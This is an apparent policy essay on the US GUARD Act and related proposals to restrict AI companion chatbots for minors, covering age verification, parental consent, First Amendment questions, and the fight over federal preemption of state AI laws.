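Supporters of a ban disagree about its scope. The Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC), a conservative think tank, has drafted a state bill that defines companions by features such as human-like traits and unprompted messages. EPPC's *Model Legislation* (2025) treats ChatGPT and Grok as general-purpose chatbots and excludes them from the ban. But in the Institute for Family Studies' *AI Protections for Minors Will Help Us Beat China*, Brad Littlejohn and Sam Hiner write that the GUARD Act would ban ChatGPT "in its current form" for minors. They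 welcome this because they want companies to rid any chatbot a child can use of features that encourage emotional dependence.

EFF's example of a chatbot saying "good question" is a much weaker objection to the substitute version, because saying that does not simulate a sustained relationship. Its other example, a store's returns chatbot, was already doubtful under the original, since both versions exclude chatbots confined to a narrow purpose. It is still hard to say whether the definition covers a general assistant that remembers a teenager and responds warmly when the teenager is upset. Researchers could apply the substitute's definition to a large sample of real conversations between teenagers and assistants and count how many meet it. If lawyers reading the same conversations disagreed about which ones meet it, the critics would be right that the wording is too vague.

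### Must every adult prove their age?

The October text requires adults to verify their age to use any covered chatbot. The substitute requires this only for companion chatbots, so whether most adults would face age checks depends on whether their usual assistant counts as a companion. Loesel assumes that ChatGPT and Claude do.

Both Senate versions of the bill accept other reliable methods of proving age besides government identification, so a face scan might qualify, although R Street says the bill bars companies from "merely estimating user age". The bill also does not set up the national database that the Reason Foundation fears. Each company would hold its own records or hire a contractor.

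The Reason Foundation's better point is that the bill's limits on keeping age data do not remove the risk of a breach. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology, notes in the Washington Examiner's *False GUARD* (2026) that hackers have repeatedly breached age-verification systems. EFF adds that a company relying on documents could shut out the millions of people who have no government ID or an outdated one.

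Littlejohn and Hiner reply that age checks are now "cheap, easy, secure, and effective", but give no figures. Age checks under the pornography laws in 25 states should by now provide some. Independent auditors could examine what data verification firms still hold a month after a check, and count the adults who fail or give up. If most adults can pass without revealing their names and firms delete the data, the privacy objection is much weaker. A large breach of records that a firm should have deleted would strengthen the objection considerably.

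### Who decides, Congress or parents?

The free-market groups are right that the ban gives parents no say. The Reason Foundation objects that a parent could try a product, judge it suitable and still have no way to allow it. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* adds that a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old differ in maturity, as do two 16-year-olds, and that children should gain independence as they grow up.

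Supporters answer that parents cannot supervise what they do not know about. EPPC cites a finding that only 37% of parents know their child has used a companion. A survey in the Family Online Safety Institute's *Parental Controls for Online Safety are Underutilized, New Study Finds* (2025) also found that only about half of parents use parental controls on tablets and 47% on smartphones. A background paper for the California Assembly describes safety controls as hard to navigate and often ineffective.

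This is a good argument for blocking companions by default, but not for a law that overrules a parent who has looked into the matter and consents. Tutor's own proposals leave more room for parents than the GUARD Act does. In the March 2025 paper, Tutor suggested a minimum age of 16 for social media, partly because it would leave parents "discretion over their teens' social media use". Tutor also recommended parental consent for app downloads.

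A ban without exceptions therefore needs evidence that parental consent fails to protect children. A study could compare teenagers whose parents knowingly allow and monitor a companion with similar teenagers who have no access. If the first group became more isolated or distressed, the case for overruling parents would be much stronger. If they did about as well, the results would favor the CHATBOT Act's approach. Some people would still believe that families should decide even if the results are often bad, and no study can resolve that disagreement.

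### What would minors lose?

R Street cites a Pew Research Center poll in which most teenagers used chatbots and more of them reported a positive effect on their lives than a negative one. The poll is about chatbots in general, and the Senate substitute might not restrict most of those. Longe gives examples closer to what the ban would cover: an autistic teenager who practices conversation with a chatbot, and a rural teenager whose nearest therapist is forty miles away. Simulated relationships are part of how such tools work, so a chatbot without them might not be an adequate replacement.

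Longe shows that these needs exist, but not that companions meet them. A trial could test this, for example, by giving some autistic teenagers a supervised practice chatbot and others ordinary social-skills coaching, then comparing how they get on with other people months later. If the chatbot helped, Congress could exempt supervised therapeutic tools and still ban other companions for minors.

Longe and Barkley also argue that a ban would make teenagers less safe. Longe says that young people in Australia and Britain evaded age checks on social media within days by using VPNs, which make a device appear to be somewhere else. Barkley adds that mainstream products are improving. ChatGPT's score on KORA, a test of child safety, rose from 37% for a model released in May 2024 to 71% for one released in March 2026.

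Tutor had anticipated the VPN problem and proposed that sites check the age of anyone connecting through a known VPN. A federal law would also help, since teenagers could no longer get around it by appearing to be in another state. Neither measure would work against a foreign app that ignores American law. Longe gives no figures for how many teenagers switched to such services. If one in twenty does, the ban may still protect most of the others, but if half do, it could easily backfire. Character.AI cut off open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, so researchers could study how many switch by asking its former teenage users what they use now.

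### Free speech after *Paxton*

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided in June 2025, the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify that their visitors are adults. The main question was how demanding a test the law had to pass. The Court chose intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important government interest and a law that does not burden much more speech than necessary. This test is easier to pass than strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law and which most laws fail. It is harder to pass than rational-basis review, which almost any sensible law survives.

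The Court's reasoning depended on the kind of speech involved. Minors have no constitutional right to material that is obscene for them, so a state may block their access to it. Adults have a right to see it, but the Court treated the age check as an incidental burden on that right.

EPPC advises states defending laws on companions to rely on the Court's statement that "adults have no First Amendment right to avoid age verification." That could help them defend the age checks, but the ban itself is harder to defend. A companion may talk to a 16-year-old about football, grief or French verbs, and minors have a right to hear nearly all of it. R Street argues that the GUARD Act would block a great deal of this protected speech even though less restrictive measures are available. Loesel compares the bill to early restrictions on violent video games. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down California's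 ban on selling those games to minors, partly because the state could not show that the games caused harm.

If a court applied strict scrutiny, Tutor's evidence about filters would matter again. In 2004 the Supreme Court kept an earlier federal law against online pornography on hold because filters seemed likely to be a less restrictive solution. The government would have to show that filters, parental controls and rules like those in the SAFE BOTs Act do not protect children from companion chatbots well enough.

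Supporters can also argue that the law regulates a product rather than speech. EPPC recommends this approach and wants states to define companions by their features instead of by what they say. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, the federal judge in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI declined to rule, at that early stage, that it does. But the Senate substitute makes the product argument harder, since it identifies a companion partly by whether it suggests affection or responds to emotional disclosures, and a court may see both as content.

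Only a court can decide which test applies, but a court applying any demanding test would want better evidence than Congress has now. Long-term studies of minors could show whether companions cause harm or mainly attract children who are already unhappy. California and New York already require disclosures and crisis referrals similar to those in the SAFE BOTs Act, according to Loesel. If minors in those states are still harmed at the same rate as elsewhere, the government could argue that milder rules are not enough.

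## The split over state AI laws

Months before the GUARD Act was introduced, Heritage and its deregulatory allies disagreed over whether states should be free to regulate AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. It would have barred states and localities from enforcing almost any law on AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". The Senate's version would instead have restricted federal broadband funds for states that did not comply.

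### Why the moratorium became a fight about children

Congress had no rules on AI companions to replace the state laws it would have suspended. A state that wanted to keep children from using companions, or just require chatbots to refer suicidal users to a crisis line, would have had to wait until 2035 or risk losing its broadband money. The disclosure and crisis-referral rules that California and New York now apply to companions would have been in doubt.

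Daniel Cochrane, a senior research associate at Heritage's technology center, made this gap his main complaint in *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers*, a June 2025 article for Fox News. He cited a warning from sixty advocacy and research organizations that chatbots had drawn teenagers into self-harm, addiction and suicide. He argued that states had been the "first line of defense" against large technology companies because Congress had not acted.

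Cochrane also thought the measure would reach well beyond chatbots. Its definition of an automated decision system was broad enough to cover TikTok's For You feed or Instagram's recommendations. At least twelve states had passed laws requiring age verification or a parent's consent before minors could use such platforms, including laws that conservatives had won in Texas, Florida and Utah. A company could have argued that the moratorium suspended those laws too.

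*10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, a page on the Senate Commerce Committee's website that argues against the moratorium, quotes the article alongside statements from 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general. The page attributes the quotation to the Heritage Foundation, but it comes from a commentary signed by Cochrane, so it is weaker evidence of an institutional position than the page suggests.

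Ted Cruz, who championed the moratorium in the Senate, tried to save it through a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. According to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*, the deal would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted certain state laws. Blackburn then withdrew from the deal. In a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium from Bill*, she said the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She wanted Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law before it blocked the states.

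Cruz said the deal had "protected kids", according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said it did nothing for children. Parents whose children had died after online harms were also asking senators to remove the provision.

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99-1 to strike the provision. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strike AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) described the measure as a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, with support from the White House's technology advisers. The Senate was less united than the margin suggests. Cruz voted to strike the provision once the deal had collapsed, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only opposing vote.

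### The preemption Heritage's authors would accept

Cochrane defended some state laws, but he accused California and Colorado of importing European-style rules that hurt small companies and developers of open-source models. He proposed that Congress block such bills with "narrow, targeted limits". He opposed a broader federal override, arguing that states had to keep their freedom to act "absent a comprehensive federal AI framework". That condition leaves open what should happen once such a framework exists.

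Cochrane and Wesley Hodges, the center's acting director, tried to answer that in August in *A Federalist Approach to AI Policy* (Hodges and Cochrane, 2025). They wrote that the moratorium had alienated "pro-family conservatives" and would have blocked sensible safeguards on mental health chatbots. They credited the "pro-family right" with defeating it, which gives their own side too much credit, since many Democrats, state officials and civil rights groups had also opposed it.

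Their alternative is modeled on company law, which lets a business incorporate in Delaware and follow Delaware's rules on its internal affairs wherever it operates. Congress would similarly let the federal government and the states issue voluntary "AI charters". A company that met a charter's conditions on matters such as child safety, transparency and data would receive some protection from lawsuits. A company that declined a charter would comply with each state's laws separately.

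The plan would take more power from states than its title implies. Hodges and Cochrane give the example of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. If Texas chartered it, California could not impose stricter rules on the issues the charter covered, which include child safety. Eleven days later, Tutor and Dorsey cited Grok's anime companion, which undresses, as a reason for mandatory age checks. Under the charter plan, a lenient state could have shielded that product from a stricter state's rules.

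Hodges and Cochrane proposed minimum federal protections to prevent a "race to the bottom," but they did not say what the minimum would be. The proposal's effect on AI companions depends almost entirely on that minimum. A ban on use by minors would make a lenient charter harmless, but a requirement only to provide a disclosure would leave the strictest states worse off than before.

### The case for one national rule

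Adam Thierer of R Street argued the opposing case before a House Judiciary subcommittee on September 18, 2025. In *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2025), he counted more than 1,000 AI-related state bills, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. Each could define "artificial intelligence" or "high risk" in its own way. A large company can pay lawyers to sort through the definitions, but a start-up may not be able to, so rules aimed at the largest firms can protect those firms from competition.

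Cochrane defended federalism by calling the states laboratories of democracy, where legislators try different rules and learn from the results. Thierer's best argument is that this experiment fails when a company cannot afford to leave California or New York and finds it easier to run one product nationwide. The strictest large state then sets the rule for everyone, and states that prefer a lighter rule never get to test it. Conservatives in Texas have reason to worry about this, because they cannot vote for the California legislators whose rules would affect them.

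He added that a fragmented market would weaken the United States against China, and that Congress had prevented a similar patchwork of state laws for railroads, airlines and the early internet. The Democratic governors of Colorado, Connecticut and New York had also complained about conflicting state rules.

These arguments apply to some AI laws more than others. A state requirement on how a laboratory trains its most advanced model affects the model that everyone uses. A rule that keeps 14-year-olds off a companion app can be limited to users in the state that passed it, as age checks on pornography sites already are. It is also hard to see how such a rule would help China. The cost to small developers is a more serious concern, though Thierer's testimony gives no estimate of it, and most bills never become law.

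Companion apps also face a patchwork of state laws. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* warned that differing state rules would complicate compliance. A small developer's app might count as a companion under one state's definition but not under another's. The GUARD Act would not entirely solve this, since it lets states go further than the federal rule.

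Thierer's proposal was much narrower than the moratorium. He wanted Congress to override state rules on the most advanced models and state requirements for algorithmic bias audits. For child safety, he suggested that federal standards agencies help states agree on common definitions. States could still enforce general laws against fraud, discrimination and other harms, and they would keep control of AI in schools, policing and elections.

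On paper, this is fairly close to Cochrane's narrow preemption. The remaining disagreement is about timing. Thierer prefers to let states punish harmful uses under existing law, which is roughly what Megan Garcia attempted when she sued Character.AI. But such a lawsuit begins after a child has been hurt, and Heritage wants to keep children away from the product in the first place.

Thierer also signed a January 28, 2026 letter to Congress organized by Americans for Prosperity, the advocacy group founded by the Koch brothers. The letter, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), has 43 signatories, including the James Madison Institute, the Abundance Institute, Americans for Tax Reform, and technology trade groups such as NetChoice. Neither Heritage nor the Reason Foundation signed, so not every opponent of the GUARD Act joined this campaign.

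The signatories asked Congress to override "certain" state laws specific to AI for a limited time while it wrote a national framework. They did not name the laws or say how long the override would last. They also did not mention children, although one signatory led a group called Stop Child Predators. They wrote that existing laws would continue to apply, but the plan could have suspended state laws on companion chatbots because those laws are specific to AI. A temporary override without an exception for such laws would repeat the problem that helped defeat the moratorium, though for a shorter period.

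### The executive order

Heritage never opposed the Trump administration's AI policy as a whole. When the White House released its AI Action Plan in July 2025, three weeks after the Senate vote, the Heritage Foundation (2025) applauded it in a news release. Hodges described the plan as "a call for a new industrial renaissance" and praised its support for data centers and chip manufacturing. The plan also suggested withholding funds from states that regulated AI too heavily. Hodges and Cochrane's only objection, two weeks later, was that the administration had not explained what would count as too heavy.

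House Republican leaders tried again that November, when they considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). The Institute for Family Studies, Heritage's partner in the family technology initiative, objected that they were doing so while House members were hearing about the harm chatbots did to children. In *The Federal Government Is Becoming an Agent of AI Chaos* (2025), it blamed "a handful of Silicon Valley executives" for the effort. Congressional leaders dropped the provision in December, according to *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

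President Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed an executive order, published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Trump directed federal agencies to put pressure on the states in several ways:

- The attorney general would set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
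- The Commerce Department would list "onerous" state laws, and states on the list would lose part of their remaining broadband money.
- Other agencies would consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.
- White House advisers would draft a bill for Congress to override conflicting state laws.

The order bars the advisers' draft bill from proposing to override state child-safety laws, but it places no such limit on the task force or the agencies that control funding. The Justice Department could therefore sue over a state's companion law even while the White House promised to leave such laws alone. The liberal Center for American Progress made this complaint in *President Trump’s AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat*, and the text of the order supports it.

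R Street Institute's *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets* presented the order as a defense of national markets. Two Heritage lawyers, Jipping and Malcolm (2025), were more doubtful in *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far*. They pointed out that Congress had passed no law for the states to conflict with. The task force would have to rely partly on the "dormant" commerce clause, a doctrine that lets courts strike down some state laws that interfere with interstate trade. The Supreme Court has said that this doctrine is mainly about states favoring their own businesses, which an AI law does not do if it treats a California company and a Texas company alike.

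They cited Texas's age-verification law for pornography sites as one that a careless federal campaign could endanger, and saw "no reason" why a national policy had to displace state efforts to protect children. But they accepted Trump's complaint about a patchwork of state laws and called a national framework "possible, even laudable". Malcolm soon left Heritage. The Washington Times (2025) reported on December 22 that he was among more than a dozen former Heritage leaders and staff joining Advancing American Freedom, a rival conservative group.

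The task force's first success was against a Colorado AI law unrelated to children, as Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, describes in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung 2026). Trump's order had criticized the law for its ban on algorithmic discrimination. In April 2026 xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and a court blocked it three days after that. The law was one of the two state models that Cochrane had been willing to see Congress stop, so the case did not test whether the administration would spare a law on companion chatbots.

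### The White House framework

The White House released its recommendations to Congress, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on March 20, 2026. The framework proposed overriding state AI laws that impose "undue burdens." Unlike the moratorium, it would also add some federal protections for children. AI services that minors are likely to use would need features to reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm, and parents would get controls over privacy, screen time and content.

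The framework may still protect state laws on AI companions less than the executive order promised. Trump had told his advisers to spare state "child safety protections" in general. The framework spares "generally applicable" laws that protect children, and gives the example of a ban on child sexual abuse material, which applies whether a person or a machine made the image. A law written only for AI companions is not generally applicable in that sense.

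Another clause would stop states from unduly burdening the use of AI for anything that is lawful without it. Since a 15-year-old can lawfully confide in a friend, a company could argue that a state may not stop them from confiding in a chatbot. A state could reply that a ban for minors is not an undue burden, or that the framework also mentions "particular laws to protect children". The framework is only a set of recommendations, so Congress would have to settle the question in the wording of a bill.

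The R Street Institute welcomed the plan in *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*. Six days after the plan's release, Tutor and Butcher called its guidance on children "useful for lawmakers" and quoted its proposal for age checks "such as parental attestation" without criticism. This is surprising because Tutor had dismissed users' unchecked statements of their age as a fig leaf a year earlier. A parent's statement is more reliable than a child's, but a website still has to establish that it comes from the child's parent.

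Tutor and Butcher wrote that a federal standard for advanced AI laboratories, AI deployment and companies' reporting duties "can be judicious". But they argued that a national framework "cannot supersede" the states' role in deciding whether and how schools use AI, and that any federal standard should exempt state laws on the subject.

The framework would already give Tutor and Butcher much of the exception they wanted. They describe it as not specifically addressing education, but it would leave alone a state's rules for its own use of AI, including in public education. Thierer had also left schools to the states. The exception could still matter for private schools or for companies that sell software directly to families. It would not cover state laws on the companions children use at home, and Tutor and Butcher did not ask for one that would.

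By June the administration was reportedly offering Congress rules on children's online safety and digital likenesses in return for preemption of some state AI laws. The offer divided the free-market side too. Loesel (2026), in *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption*, objected that the deal would "trade free expression online for free markets", although Loesel's employer, the James Madison Institute, had signed the January letter asking for preemption.

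### Did new staff change the position?

During these months, Heritage brought in two people whose backgrounds suggested a more favorable view of preemption. In March the Heritage Foundation (2026) announced that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, would join the technology center as a visiting fellow. Thierer's testimony cites two articles Ball co-wrote, including the 2024 piece "Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation". Thierer used that piece to support federal control over the most advanced models, a narrower subject than chatbots for children. Heritage's announcement mentions neither children nor preemption, and a visiting fellow does not set the center's policy.

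Bret Swanson's appointment as director on June 1 matters more. According to the Heritage Foundation, Swanson had run a technology research firm since 2008 and helped found the technology program at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank long associated with free markets.

Swanson's June paper with Jay Richards treats state laws quite differently from Cochrane's article of a year earlier. Cochrane had attributed the fear of a patchwork to the moratorium's supporters and praised states for experimenting. Swanson and Richards are thankful that the federal system divides power, but they describe the hundreds of state proposals as a product of "panicked overreactions". They write that a patchwork of "conflicting and ill-considered state laws" would end America's competitive edge, a view close to Thierer's.

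The paper stops short of asking Congress to override state AI laws, and it does not side with the industry on every question. It criticizes "accelerationists" who think AI's benefits are so large that nobody should worry much about privacy or pornography. Its stated purpose is to describe the policy landscape, which partly explains why it recommends so little. It carries Heritage's usual disclaimer.

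The change in tone also began before either appointment. Cochrane accepted narrow preemption in June 2025, Jipping and Malcolm called a national framework laudable that December, and Tutor and Butcher wrote in March 2026 that a federal standard could be judicious. Heritage's authors became more comfortable with national rules while the administration they supported was asking for them. The administration's requests may have influenced them more than the new director did, though the dates alone don't prove it. None of them proposed overriding state laws that protect children from chatbots or withdrew the earlier call to keep minors off AI companions.

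The center still published conflicting views that summer. In *Meta Abandons Its AI-Generating Tool, but Public-Safety Guardrails Are Needed*, published on July 27, Tutor (2026) criticized Meta for letting people make AI images from public Instagram accounts unless the owners opted out. Meta had withdrawn the tool after an outcry, but Tutor argued that consumers had been lucky and that companies would keep pushing the limits "without meaningful guardrails", including a privacy law.

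Three days later, Swanson (2026), in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, complained of "thousands of anti-AI bills" in the states and argued that "the best regulation is often robust competition". Swanson mentioned children only in a list, with families, education and labor markets, of areas where AI presents "real challenges". Competition is an odd remedy for the harm Tutor and Dorsey had described, because companion apps compete partly by being harder to stop using. Neither of the July articles mentions AI companions.
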